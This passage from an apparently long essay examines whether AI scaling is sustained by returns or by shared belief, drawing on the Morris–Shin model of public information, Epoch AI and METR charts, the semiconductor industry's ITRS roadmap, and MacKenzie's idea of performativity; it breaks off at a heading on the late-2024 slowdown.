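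Suppose the chip maker and the lender both read the figure on Epoch AI's website instead. The chip maker can assume that the lender has seen it, and that the lender assumes the same about the chip maker. Neither has learned anything new about AI, but each is more confident that the other will act. In the earlier game between a lab and its supplier, that confidence determined whether both expanded or both waited.

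Game theorists call something common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A website of public trend data only approximates this, because some lenders will never open it and others will open it and not believe it. Even if they all read and believed it, only an estimate of the trend would become common knowledge, and that estimate could be wrong.

The charts increasingly show what individual developers are doing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) added estimates of how much compute five leading developers, including OpenAI, use for research, training and serving customers. A lab's suppliers and rivals can look up an estimate of its capacity and compare it with what the lab tells them.

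### How a shared error grows

The economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, worked out how much weight people give to information that they know others have. In their model, people want to choose an action close to both the truth and what everyone else chooses. They all see one public signal, such as a chart, and each also sees a private signal. Both signals contain random errors.

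Let p be the precision of the public signal and q that of each private one, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error. Let r be the importance of matching other people, from 0 for someone who cares only about the truth up to nearly 1 for someone who cares almost entirely about matching. Then each person gives the public signal a weight of

p / (p + q(1 − r))

and the private signal gets the rest. If r is 0, this is just p / (p + q), the usual way to combine two pieces of evidence. If p and q are equal and r is 0.5, the weight on the public signal rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

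The weight rises because the chart is more useful than private evidence for guessing what others will do. If other people rely on the chart, I should rely on it a little more than its accuracy justifies. They reason the same way about me and rely on it more too, so I have to adjust again. The adjustments get smaller each time, and the formula gives the weight they converge to.

As an example, suppose demand for chips next year will be 100 units, but a public chart points to 130. Companies' private estimates vary, but they average 100. If the chart is as precise as each private estimate, the average company plans as follows:

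| Importance of matching others (r) | Weight on the chart | Average plan |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 40% | 112 |
| 0 | 50% | 115 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 120 |
| 0.8 | 83% | 125 |

Averaging over many companies cancels their private errors but not the chart's error, because they all share it. The more the companies want to match each other, the more this shared error matters.

The top row covers companies that would rather do the opposite of what others do. Rival labs are a bit like this, since in the earlier game a lab gained less from scaling if its rival scaled too. Labs should rely on their own evidence, which they have plenty of in their private loss curves. Suppliers and lenders need others to act with them and have less private evidence, so an error in a public chart should affect them more.

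People who want to coordinate are also slow to abandon a chart when it becomes less accurate. Suppose its precision falls to half that of their private evidence, perhaps because the benchmark behind it has saturated. Someone who cares only about accuracy would cut the chart's weight to one third, but someone who also wants to coordinate, with r = 0.5, would still give it a weight of one half.

Morris and Shin showed that better public information can make people worse off overall because they rely on it too much. The economist Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that this can happen only if the public signal is less than an eighth as precise as private information. A lab's own loss curves may be that much more precise than a public chart, but a lender's private information almost certainly isn't, so for lenders a rough chart is probably much better than none.

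The model assumes that the truth stays the same whatever people do. This is an important omission for AI, because demand for chips changes with what people do. If companies build for 120 units instead of 100, chips become cheaper and easier to get, labs may train larger models, and the chart looks more accurate than it was. An overestimate of ability is much less self-fulfilling, because belief can't change what a given recipe and amount of compute will produce.

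### Who uses the charts

Anthropic is the best-documented user of the ECI. It used its own version of the index when assessing Claude Mythos Preview under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the safeguards its models need. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary, says this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, combined with Epoch AI's public data.

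Anthropic tested whether progress was speeding up in a way that might point to AI improving itself. It fitted two lines to its models' scores and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.28, depending on where the lines met. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for the new model, so its score was uncertain. Anthropic concluded that the acceleration was real but that human research had caused it.

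METR's later assessment of Anthropic also drew on the index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the assessment's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz says the assessment led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. Google DeepMind funded the research behind the index, and two of its researchers were among the five authors.

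Governments read these charts too. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, calls METR's chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned. The European Union's AI Act applies extra rules to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Many developers don't disclose their compute, so outside estimates help to show which models might be covered. In a mid-2025 count, Epoch AI identified 33 models above the threshold. Epoch also claims on its trends page that leaders at OpenAI and DeepMind trust its work, though this is marketing copy placed above an offer of consultancy.

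None of this shows that a chart changed what anyone spent. Anthropic used the index to assess risk, not to order chips, and a government can cite a chart without buying anything. Lenders and suppliers have the most use for public information, so it is reasonable to infer that they take some account of the charts. But revenue and customer demand were rising over the same period, and their effects are hard to separate from those of the charts.

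A better test would be a case where a chart changed but the models did not, as happened in March 2026 when METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its time horizon estimates. If the chart influences spending, the correction should have shifted some investment plans, though probably by too little to notice among the other events of that spring.

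## How this differs from the semiconductor roadmap

A company that makes memory chips or cooling equipment can learn from Epoch AI's charts roughly how fast training compute is growing, but not what it has to have ready by 2029 or whether anyone knows how to make it. The semiconductor industry published this kind of information for more than twenty years in the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), but AI companies have no equivalent.

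### How the roadmap worked

The roadmap began as an American project. According to Spencer and Seidel's *International Technology Roadmaps*, Gordon Moore chaired the workshop that led to the first edition. About 200 people met in Texas for three days in November 1992. Industry associations from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined the American one as sponsors in 1998.

Volunteers wrote the semiconductor roadmap. The ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2003 Edition Executive Summary* (2003) reports 936 of them, including 549 from chip makers and 181 from suppliers of equipment and materials. Most of the rest came from universities and research institutes. Working groups for lithography (printing the circuit pattern), testing, packaging and other fields each filled in tables of technical requirements for dates up to 15 years ahead. The groups rewrote the whole document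 in odd-numbered years and corrected the tables in even-numbered years.

The roadmap's working groups planned backwards from the pace they wanted. In 1994 they assumed that Moore's law would hold for another 15 years, partly because they could not agree on how it would slow down. A central team set the headline targets, which the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) described as a "top-down business incentive" to keep the working groups from becoming too conservative.

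The colour of a cell showed how close the industry was to meeting the target. White meant that manufacturers had a solution and were refining it, yellow that they knew of one, and red that nobody knew of one they could manufacture. A fourth marking covered temporary workarounds. The industry called the red region the "Red Brick Wall". The ITRS insisted that a red number was a warning, not a target, and complained that some readers assumed every number in the tables would come true.

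### One target, from table to factory

In a transistor, a thin insulating film separates the gate, which switches the current on and off, from the silicon that carries it. The gate works well only if it has enough capacitance, which for each unit of area is proportional to

k / t

where t is the film's thickness and k, the dielectric constant, depends on the material. As transistors shrank, engineers kept the same material, silicon dioxide, and made it thinner. In Intel's 65-nanometre chips it was down to 1.2 nanometres, or five atomic layers, according to Semiconductor Today. Electrons tunnel through a film that thin, which wastes power and heats the chip. A material with six times the k can be six times as thick, 7.2 nanometres in this case, and give the same capacitance with much less leakage.

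Gargini (2023), in *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues*, recalls that the physicist Carver Mead foresaw the problem in 1971 and that Moore was asking by 1991 what the industry would do about it. The 1997 roadmap drew wide attention to it. According to Physics Today's *Semiconductor industry switches to hafnium-based transistors* (2008), two industry research consortia, one of them SEMATECH, then funded a centre at North Carolina State University, where researchers from 14 universities tested hundreds of combinations of materials. They identified the hafnium oxide family as the best candidate for the insulator.

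Chip makers also needed a machine that could lay down such a film evenly. In 1999 the Dutch equipment maker ASM International bought Microchemistry, a Finnish company that could deposit material one atomic layer at a time. A year later ASM International (2000) and Philips announced a film of zirconium, aluminium and oxygen for 70-nanometre devices. The 1994 roadmap had scheduled that size for 2010, so the supplier was working about ten years ahead of schedule. *ASM International's innovative divisions* (van Duijn, 2021) reports that Microchemistry and other new divisions consumed the profits of ASM's successful ones.

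SEMATECH then declined to build prototypes, but IMEC, a Belgian research centre, showed that the new transistor was feasible. Intel's engineers had enough evidence to commit to the design in late 2004, according to IEEE Spectrum (2007). Intel launched the chips in November 2007, ten years after the roadmap that had publicised the problem. ASM says its machine was the first to deposit a hafnium-based film in high-volume production.

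Gargini credits the roadmap with mobilising this effort, but he helped to run it and chairs its successor. Intel, IBM and Bell Labs had secretly started their own research before the universities joined. Van Duijn attributes ASM's purchase to its founder's taste for expansion and does not mention the roadmap. So the industry might have found hafnium without it. More certainly, the roadmap let universities and suppliers work on the same problem, to roughly the same date, without seeing Intel's plans.

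### Point by point

| | ITRS | AI scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the forecast | Chip makers, suppliers and researchers together | Each lab for itself, and outsiders such as Epoch AI for the public |
| Dates | Targets up to 15 years ahead | None in the scaling law, a growth rate in the public charts |
| Unsolved problems | Red cells | No shared list |
| Who sees the data | Anyone, free of charge | Closed labs keep their curves of loss against compute private |
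| Who bears the cost of a miss | The late company, and partners that were ready too soon | The same companies, but contracts decide much of who pays |
| Revision | Every year, in public | Each company changes its own plans, and others find out later |

The missing dates matter because a scaling law fits almost any timetable. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, shows how to add one. Suppose a lab uses the same physical resources every year, but the efficiency with which it turns them into compute doubles β times a year. After t years, its cumulative compute has grown by a factor of

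1 + (2<sup>βt</sup> − 1) / (β ln 2)

Chip makers had agreed on which pace of improvement to plan for. Lu notes that AI has "no single accepted cadence", because hardware, algorithms and the cost of running models improve at different speeds. The assumed pace changes how long a lab needs to reduce its loss. With Lu's illustrative exponent of 0.063, cutting the part of the loss above the floor by a quarter takes 96 times the compute. That takes a lab 95 years if efficiency never improves, about 10 if it doubles every two years, as in Moore's law, and about seven and a half if it doubles every 16 months, as one study found for image-recognition algorithms between 2012 and 2019.

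When a date in the roadmap moved, the change reached everyone who depended on it. The working groups tied many of their rows to a "driver", such as the size of a chip's smallest features, and if the central team moved the driver forward by a year, those rows moved with it by default. An AI supplier has to piece such changes together from announcements like Microsoft's lower spending forecast of October 2026.

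Revisions to the roadmap could also improve the outlook for a target. Around 2001, the ITRS warned that most of the red areas lay within five years, and the 2001 edition showed a possible wall in 2005 or 2006. By 2003, research had delayed some of these difficulties. Other targets were met early. The 1994 roadmap projected 100-nanometre features for 2007, but the 2003 edition listed them as in production in 2003. This may be partly because companies measured themselves against each other's progress on the roadmap. The ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2007 Edition Executive Summary* (2007) mentions this habit when it acknowledges that the roadmap was to some extent a self-fulfilling prophecy.

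The least intuitive difference is in the consequences of missing a target. The semiconductor roadmap was not binding, although it looks much more like a binding plan than AI scaling does. The ITRS stated that taking part committed no company to the targets and that nobody should use them in a legal dispute. Chip makers had to keep up because of competition, since one that falls a generation behind can lose customers for years, according to ICLE, a law and economics research centre. AI has no written plan, yet Anthropic's contracts oblige it to pay for much of its future capacity whether or not it needs it.

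### What had to be ready, and when

Most of these differences come from the forecasts' different purposes. The ITRS coordinated companies whose products were useless without each other's. A supplier earns nothing from a new insulator until lithography, wiring and testing equipment for the same generation of chips are ready too. Suppose a generation needs 16 technologies, one for each working group in 2007, and each has an independent 90% chance of being ready on time. The chance that all 16 are ready on time is only about 19%. A supplier that finishes early has to wait for the slowest one, and has less reason to start if it expects that wait.

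A table of dates reduces this risk by showing each supplier when the others aim to be ready and which of them are stuck. *Roadmap evolution* (Gargini, 2017) calls for a "cooperative and synchronized allocation" of the industry's resources. A scaling law can't coordinate suppliers this way because it doesn't specify what each one has to do, including the company that makes the electrical transformers for the substation.

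AI companies get some of the dates in their plans from Nvidia. In March 2025, Nvidia announced which chips it planned to release each year until 2028. For 2027 it described racks that would draw 600 kilowatts, about five times as much as its racks drew at the time. A data-centre builder can design the power supply and cooling for such a rack before it exists. Other dates come from contracts, such as the delivery dates in Anthropic's TPU agreements.

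Nvidia's announced product dates and the dates in supply contracts work as a partial roadmap, but Nvidia alone sets the first, and each contract binds only its parties. Nvidia has no reason to plan for Google's chips, and its product announcements don't mark the problems that nobody yet knows how to solve, as the red cells did in the tables of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). Chipmakers can still consult the ITRS's successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, which also covers the next 15 years. But its 2023 committee had members only from Europe, Japan and the United States, while most of the advanced chips and memory for AI come from Taiwan and Korea.

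### Why no AI consortium wrote one

The leading AI labs discuss safety through the Frontier Model Forum, and other consortia write standards for benchmarks and for connecting chips, but none of these bodies publishes a dated list of what frontier training will need. OpenAI's recent proposal for common limits on loss would require a shared document, but one meant to hold progress back.

Chip makers were rivals too, yet they supplied more than half of the people who wrote the roadmap, so rivalry alone doesn't explain the difference well. A better explanation, from SEMATECH's early history, is that rivals could cooperate on their suppliers but not on their own manufacturing methods. Fourteen American companies and the US government founded SEMATECH in 1987 to regain the lead in memory chips from Japan, and each side put in $100 million a year. Gargini writes that it stalled because no company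 really wanted to hand over its secrets. After about three years it turned to helping the American equipment makers that all its members bought from, and this succeeded.

AI labs have more to hide than chipmakers did. To explain what it will need in five years, a lab would have to reveal its data and training methods, which give it much of its advantage. Labs also have less need for a consortium like SEMATECH, because their main suppliers are thriving, whereas the equipment makers that SEMATECH rescued were close to going out of business.

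Competition law restricts what such a document could contain, though it probably doesn't rule one out. In the United States, an agreement between competitors on prices or output is illegal in itself. A 1984 law is more lenient toward joint research. It requires courts to weigh the benefits against the harms, and it lowers the damages for ventures that register. A list of technical problems would probably be safe, but a table of how much compute each lab planned to buy, and when, could look like an agreement on output.

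The largest AI companies also have little need for a public roadmap because suppliers will plan privately with customers as large as Amazon or Microsoft. The chip industry moved in the same direction as it consolidated, from around twenty companies making leading-edge chips at the start of the century to four by 2015. Gargini says that by then, companies that design chips without making them had taken over much of the industry's direction. The last ITRS replaced its 17 working groups with seven teams, and the successor roadmap was announced in May 2016, as Semiconductor Digest reports. A shared roadmap is most useful to an industry with many buyers and suppliers, none of them large enough to set the dates alone.

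### Speed against warning

AI labs can change direction quickly because they have no roadmap document to revise. OpenAI didn't need a committee's approval to move from larger pretraining runs to models that reason at length, and its rivals followed within months. The semiconductor industry often took longer. In 1987, planners listed X-rays among the options for printing 0.35-micrometre features, and only in 1994 did the industry decide that it could extend its existing optical method instead. Spencer and Seidel admit that a roadmap is out of date as soon as it is finished. Theirs cost about $1 million a year, so money is not the obstacle to keeping one current.

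The drawback of this speed is that nobody in AI has the job of announcing that a target has no known solution. OpenAI disclosed its years of little progress in pretraining only after they had ended, when suppliers had already been building for larger runs. If AI had a shared roadmap, its working group for pretraining might have coloured the next target red in 2024 to show that it had no known solution. Researchers elsewhere could then have worked on the problem, and a lender could have asked what would happen if they failed. Epoch AI publishes studies of possible bottlenecks such as finance, but it can't see the labs' failed runs.

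It was also easy for chip makers to admit to a red cell in the roadmap, because it meant that the whole industry had no known way to meet a target. No chip maker had to reveal that it was stuck, and suppliers could use the red cells as a list of things to invent and sell. An AI lab that admitted on its own that it was stuck would alarm its investors and help its competitors, and it still wouldn't find out whether those competitors had the same problem.

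## Is the trend sustained by belief or by the technology?

AI companies have no written roadmap, yet the compute behind the largest training runs has grown at a fairly steady pace for more than a decade. The returns from the technology may be so good that any informed company would keep buying chips, or companies may buy them partly because they all expect the growth to continue.

### Three hypotheses

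Under the returns hypothesis, larger runs produce improvements worth more than they cost, and any investor who saw the labs' data would pay for them, so belief matters only because it is accurate. Under the overbelief hypothesis, companies spend more than the results justify because they are convinced that the big payoff is still to come. Under the feedback hypothesis, spending improves the models, and the improvement convinces people to spend more.

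A little arithmetic shows how feedback works. Suppose that an extra $1 billion of spending improves models by g units, and that each unit of improvement persuades investors to add h billion dollars. The first billion then attracts another gh billion, which attracts (gh)<sup>2</sup> billion, and so on. If gh is less than 1, the total is

1 / (1 − gh) billion dollars

The technology determines g, while h depends on what investors believe. With gh = 0.8, the first billion leads to 5 billion in all, and halving either g or h reduces that total to 1.67 billion. The growth needs both, so if this hypothesis is right, the trend can't be divided into a share caused by belief and a share caused by technology.

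The hypotheses differ most in what they predict when returns and confidence move apart:

| Hypothesis | If returns fall but confidence holds | If returns hold but confidence or credit fails |
|---|---|---|
| Returns | New orders soon fall | New orders recover as other investors see the profits on offer |
| Overbelief | New orders continue for years | New orders collapse, and little of value is lost |
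| Feedback | New orders fall after some delay, and progress slows further | New orders fall, and models then improve more slowly |

The table refers to new orders because total spending would be misleading. Anthropic has signed contracts that run into the 2040s, so it would keep paying for compute for years after it stopped believing that more compute would improve its models.

Anyone running such a test also has to define "returns" in advance. *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) shows how easily a trend survives if people keep redefining it. Moore slowed his forecast in 1975, and popular accounts later settled on a doubling every 18 months. By the early 1980s people also treated the law as a rule about memory chips, because microprocessors had fewer transistors and would have fallen below the line. Similarly, someone who measures AI by pretraining loss one year, exam scores the next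 and task length the year after can nearly always find a measure that is still improving.

In 2025, OpenAI ran something like a small version of the test. Epoch AI estimates that it trained GPT-5 with less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Transformer, an AI publication, gives two reasons: even the richest companies need time to build data centres, and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. So OpenAI cut back on one use of compute when another improved performance more, which is hard to explain if it simply believed in ever-larger pretraining runs. But its total spending on compute kept growing. The returns hypothesis explains the switch between methods well, but it is less clear that it explains how much OpenAI spends in total.

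In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI expects investors to fund one step, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide whether to fund the next, much as the returns hypothesis predicts. But it also expects the wait between starting a project and releasing a product to lengthen as projects grow. A longer wait makes each decision depend more on a forecast and allows a mistaken belief to survive longer.

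### Using a model, and making it true

Donald MacKenzie, whose essay *AI's Scale* describes OpenAI's early faith in scaling, has studied self-fulfilling models for decades. His best-known case is the Black–Scholes–Merton formula for pricing options, which are rights to buy or sell a share at a fixed price by a certain date. Traders adopted the formula in the 1970s, and for a time market prices moved closer to its predictions.

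MacKenzie called this "performativity" and distinguished several degrees of it, which Mäki (2013), in *Performativity*, quotes in full. In "generic" performativity, people simply use a piece of economics. It is "effective" if their use of it has an effect on the economy. It is "Barnesian", after the sociologist Barry Barnes, if their use of it makes the economy more like the theory. Here is how the distinction applies to AI:

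| | Scaling law | Scaling trend |
|---|---|---|
| People use it | Labs choose model sizes and budgets with it | Suppliers and lenders forecast demand with it |
| Using it changes the world | Labs order more chips | Companies build factories and data centres |
| Using it makes the world more like it | Hardly at all | Probably, but nobody knows by how much |

Only the bottom row bears on whether the belief is self-fulfilling, because the top two are easy to satisfy. Ortmann (2026), in *But what is 'Performativity of Science'?*, points out that traders are part of the market, so they change it just by switching to a different model. Labs are part of the AI industry in the same sense. Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, likewise finds performativity uninteresting if it is true of every social practice.

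Ortmann remarks that astronomers don't create stars by publishing theories about them. The scaling law is nearly as independent of its users, with the small exception that people choose the training recipe. Beren (2026), drawing on experience training models, writes in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* that scaling is harder than people now assume. A lab that trusts the curve will look for methods that keep its models on it, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.

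The scaling trend is harder to judge than option pricing, where MacKenzie could compare prices before and after traders had the formula. In *AI's Scale*, MacKenzie cites an estimate that the compute used in leading training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since the early 2010s. Growth was therefore about as fast before Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling curves in 2020 as it was afterwards. If the curves had started the race to scale up, growth should have sped up after 2020.

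However, the scaling law may have sustained a pace of growth that began without it. The early growth was cheap. AlexNet, the image classifier that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, was trained on two graphics chips in a student's bedroom, and a researcher can multiply a budget that small by five without outside funding. A lab that wants to multiply $500 million by five has to persuade lenders, chip makers and power companies, and showing them a scaling curve is a good way to do it.

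Mäki objects to the word "performativity" because it suggests that theories shape the economy, when people do so through ordinary causes and effects. By this reasoning, anyone who thinks that belief sustains the trend should be able to name someone who would have decided differently without that belief. The lenders who financed Anthropic's data centres before its revenue rose are good candidates. Google is a weaker candidate because it had its own AI chips and scaling data.

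MacKenzie also describes the opposite effect, in which people undermine a model by using it. In *Counterperformativity*, MacKenzie and Bamford distinguish this from ordinary failure, since using the model must cause the results that contradict it. This may already be happening in AI. Machine translation has filled the web with bad Maltese, and the language researcher Lonneke van der Plas told MacKenzie that a model trained on as much of it as possible is much worse than one trained on carefully selected text. If AI companies also fill the web with poor text in other languages, they will make it harder to improve models by training on more web text.

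Foss (2006), in *Pomo Periscope VI*, finds this too convenient, because a theory with one name for success and another for failure fits any outcome. Foss also argues that theories change reality only to the extent that they are true. Applied to AI, this means that no amount of enthusiasm would have produced GPT-4 if larger models had not been better. MacKenzie would not disagree, since, as Healy notes, he rejects as crude the idea that authoritative people could have made any option formula come true.

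### How computer designers used a forecast

MacKenzie's 1996 essay collection, *Knowing Machines*, calls Moore's law a belief that became self-fulfilling because engineers and investors based their decisions on it. Moore eventually said much the same. For a long time he could not bring himself to call it Moore's law, but he relaxed once it "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress", as van Gerven quotes him in *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*.

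*Knowing Machines* describes one such decision. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, supercomputer designers broadly agreed on how fast their machines would improve, for example tenfold every five years. The designer of the ETA 10 decided that it had to be ten times as fast as its predecessor. A chip expert told him to expect a fourfold gain from better components, so he needed another factor of 2.5, which he got by having several processors work at once.

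The forecast also led designers to aim for the expected rate rather than the highest possible one. A faster machine would have been riskier and more expensive, and few supercomputers cost more than $20 million. This suggests that results clustering around the expected pace, even when the technology would allow a faster one, are another sign of a self-fulfilling trend.

GPT-3 took about 75 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 took about 67 times as much as GPT-3, according to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*. The similar increases may mean that OpenAI had a customary idea of how much bigger each generation should be. But two increases are very little evidence, and OpenAI also decides when a model gets a new number.

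MacKenzie treats a lasting technological trend as an institution, like money, that continues because people have an interest in it and expect it to continue. It can continue even if the people involved dislike it. Some opponents of ever more accurate nuclear missiles thought accuracy would tempt governments to strike first, but they did not resist because they assumed nobody could stop the trend, and their silence helped make that assumption true. AI researchers who would prefer a slower race but join it because they think it will happen anyway are in a similar position.

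### The case for the technology

The best evidence for the returns hypothesis is how well the curves have held, since belief doesn't usually produce such regular results. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Lu adds that the relation has held across changes in model design, in number formats and in how much of a model is used for each token.

There is also a plausible reason for the curves, although no theory has yet won general acceptance. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, describe a leading hypothesis, that the power law comes from the data. A toy version works like this. Suppose that text contains a great many patterns, some common and most of them rare, and that the k-th most common one is responsible for a share of the error proportional to k<sup>−(1+a)</sup>. A model that has learned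 the n most common patterns still makes the errors due to all the others. These add up to an amount proportional to

n<sup>−a</sup>

If the number of patterns a model learns grows in proportion to compute, the error follows a power law. With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the error by 11%, as in the 2020 study. Returns diminish because the model has already learned the common patterns, and the remaining ones are rarer.

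A power law with this origin would not depend on what investors think. The regularity is reliable enough to plan with, but Lavie and colleagues warn that the exponents are not universal. They can change with how researchers prepare the data, and even the power-law form may be an artefact of how researchers fit the curve.

Customers provide different evidence. Anthropic's revenue grew about fivefold in roughly half a year, and most of it came from businesses that could leave at any time. They had no stake in the scaling trend and paid because they found the product useful. The models have also improved greatly, and OpenAI's now produce groundbreaking mathematics. This progress weakens the objection, made in a Fortune commentary (2025), that predicting words is not the deep comprehension that true AI would require. The commentary also warned that scaling laws are observations that might not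 hold forever, and that warning still applies.

Someone who thinks overbelief sustains the trend can accept all this and reply that useful models don't prove that the next tenfold increase in compute is worth its price. Revenue in 2026 comes from everything the labs have done, including better data, reinforcement learning and product design, so it doesn't show what they would have earned with half the chips.

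### The case for belief

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, worked out how quickly the price of improvement could rise. Its estimates concern the share of AI-written computer programs that work:

| Computing budget | Programs that work | Cost of each extra percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 65% | |
| $100 million | 75% | $9 million |
| $1 billion | 80% | $180 million |
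| $1 trillion | 90% | About $100 billion |

Nobody would pay $100 billion for one percentage point on such a test, and nobody had to. CSET noted that users had already beaten the table's figures by applying existing models more cleverly, and labs have since passed 90% on tests of short programs for a tiny fraction of a trillion dollars. The table may be right about what scale alone would cost, but it was far too pessimistic about progress because it left out gains from ingenuity.

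The last few percentage points of improvement can also be worth far more than the earlier ones, as CSET recognised. Suppose a job consists of 20 programs and fails if any one of them does. If each program works 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole job succeeds 1.2% of the time. If each works 90% of the time, the job succeeds 12% of the time, so a ten-point improvement in the model gives the customer about ten times as many finished jobs.

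The hope of winning the whole market can justify even more spending, and labs that overestimate their chances may together spend more than the market is worth. Suppose the best lab will earn $100 billion and the others nothing. If five labs each correctly believe they have a 20% chance of winning, each should spend at most $20 billion, for a total of no more than $100 billion. If each believes it has a 40% chance, each is willing to spend up to $40 billion, for a total of up to $200 billion. The labs can make this mistake even if they are all right about the scaling law, because loss curves don't measure a lab's chance of winning.

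Sceptics have been overconfident as well. In *AI scaling myths*, published in June 2024, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that people were reading too much into the scaling curves. They wrote that loss is not the same as ability, and that earlier trends, such as rising processor speeds, had ended. They also saw commercial pressure towards smaller models. They were right that labs would stop relying on ever-larger models, but the models' abilities continued to grow quickly by other means. Many people in the industry had turned against model scaling by December 2024, when Narayanan, Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl wrote in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that it was premature to declare model scaling dead.

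### Rivals that nobody tests

Belief in a technology can also make it look better than its competitors by depriving them of users and research. Engineers improve a technology as they use it, so an early lead attracts more of both while rivals stagnate. MacKenzie concludes that some technologies may be "best because they have triumphed, rather than triumphing because they are best". His example is the laser gyroscope, an instrument for aircraft navigation. *Machines and Us*, Christianity Today's review of MacKenzie's book, summarises his finding that the device came to dominate largely through a self-fulfilling prophecy rather than intrinsic superiority.

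Sara Hooker, a former head of Cohere Labs who also worked at Google DeepMind, makes a related case about AI in *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. She argues that belief in scaling brought industry labs a windfall of capital, marginalized universities and led companies to stop publishing. Researchers without huge budgets could no longer take part, so the field heard less from the people most likely to try other approaches.

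Her evidence is that small models now often beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. She found the same pattern in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard, according to *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, an essay by the investor Dubach.

But these comparisons count parameters, and a small model can take a lot of compute to train. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which takes roughly 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Falcon 180B, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Falcon was 22 times as large but used only about five times as much compute. A fivefold reduction is still impressive and shows that training methods improve quickly. More compute can still help, though, because a lab with better methods can also scale them up. Hooker has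 since co-founded a company, Adaption Labs, so she has a stake in the argument, as the AI labs do.

The crowding-out argument doesn't depend on these comparisons, and the usual evidence for scaling can't refute it. If nearly all the money goes to one approach, that approach will produce nearly all the successes, whether or not another would have done better with the same support. In an earlier essay, Hooker called one version of this the "hardware lottery", in which an idea wins because it suits the available chips. Doubters in finance seem to be scarce as well. *Scaling Law Skepticism*, from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, says its writer had hardly come across an ardent sceptic of scaling laws, whereas Moore's law had many.

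The history of neural networks supports both sides. For decades, most of the field neglected them and worked on systems that applied logical rules to knowledge collected from experts. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the main advocates of neural networks, later said that the early ones had failed mainly because they were too small. One approach can therefore crowd out another for a long time. But neural networks won once suitable chips became cheap, and they needed only two of those chips and a contest with an agreed score.

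Today's labs can look for such an upset at low cost by training small models with a rival design, fitting a curve and checking whether it falls faster than their own. They have a strong incentive to do this, since a better curve would save them billions of dollars. The method works for ideas that lower the loss in small models on existing chips, but it would miss an approach that needs different hardware or becomes useful only after years of refinement. The crowding-out argument is strongest for these approaches.

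### Why efficiency has to keep doubling

A trend can also end because engineers fail to keep it affordable, even if everyone still believes in it. Lu's paper of March 2026 argues that scaling can continue only if they repeatedly double the efficiency of computing. He separates two things that people call compute. "Logical compute" is the work that a model of plain, standard design would require, and this is what enters the scaling law. The physical burden is the energy needed to carry it out:

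energy = logical compute / efficiency

With Lu's illustrative exponent, each 25% cut in the loss above the floor takes 96 times as much logical compute. If the starting run uses one gigawatt-hour and efficiency never improves, the run after one cut uses 96 gigawatt-hours, and the run after two uses about 9,250, more than a large nuclear reactor produces in a year. To keep the energy constant, engineers would have to double efficiency between six and seven times for every cut, so a single breakthrough is not enough.

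The doublings can come from several smaller improvements combined, not only from better chips. Lu writes efficiency roughly as the product of four factors: the chips, the number formats, the model's design and the software that runs it. If engineers make the chips 1.4 times as efficient, the number formats 1.2 times, and the design and software 1.1 times each, overall efficiency slightly more than doubles. In practice the factors interact, so the total gain isn't exactly their product.

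Efficiency gains are not strictly required, because a lab can also spend more. If compute has to grow fivefold a year for five years, or 3,125-fold, starting from a $500 million run, the final run costs about $49 billion if the compute a dollar buys doubles every year. It costs about $6.4 billion if that amount triples every year. The faster efficiency improves, the less money labs have to raise from people who believe the trend will continue.

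Belief helps with the engineering too. Lu describes Moore's law as a way to coordinate an industry in which repeated doublings were physically plausible. Engineers who expect demand for cheaper compute to continue will spend years on a new number format or memory design. Some progress has been very fast, with the price of running a model with GPT-3.5's score on one exam-style benchmark falling more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024, or halving about four times a year. But that is the price of using a model with a fixed score. Training a better one is a different problem, and Lu does not treat the two rates of progress as comparable.

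Some of these gains can't be repeated indefinitely. Labs have moved from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit and sometimes 4-bit ones, and each halving lets a chip do about twice as much. Two more halvings would take 4-bit numbers down to a single bit, which is the limit. Engineers will then need to find other ways to double performance, and they may not succeed.

*Knowing Machines* offers a precedent. In the 1960s people widely expected airliners to keep getting faster, as they had for decades. Engineers built Concorde, which flew at twice the speed of sound, but it used so much fuel per passenger that only two airlines bought it. Airliners today fly no faster than they did in the 1960s.

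## What happens when returns weaken

In the winter of 2024–25, several news organisations reported that larger pretraining runs had disappointed AI labs. The labs bought more chips anyway. This episode is the closest thing to a test of whether investment depends on results or on belief in scaling.

### The slowdown of late 2024

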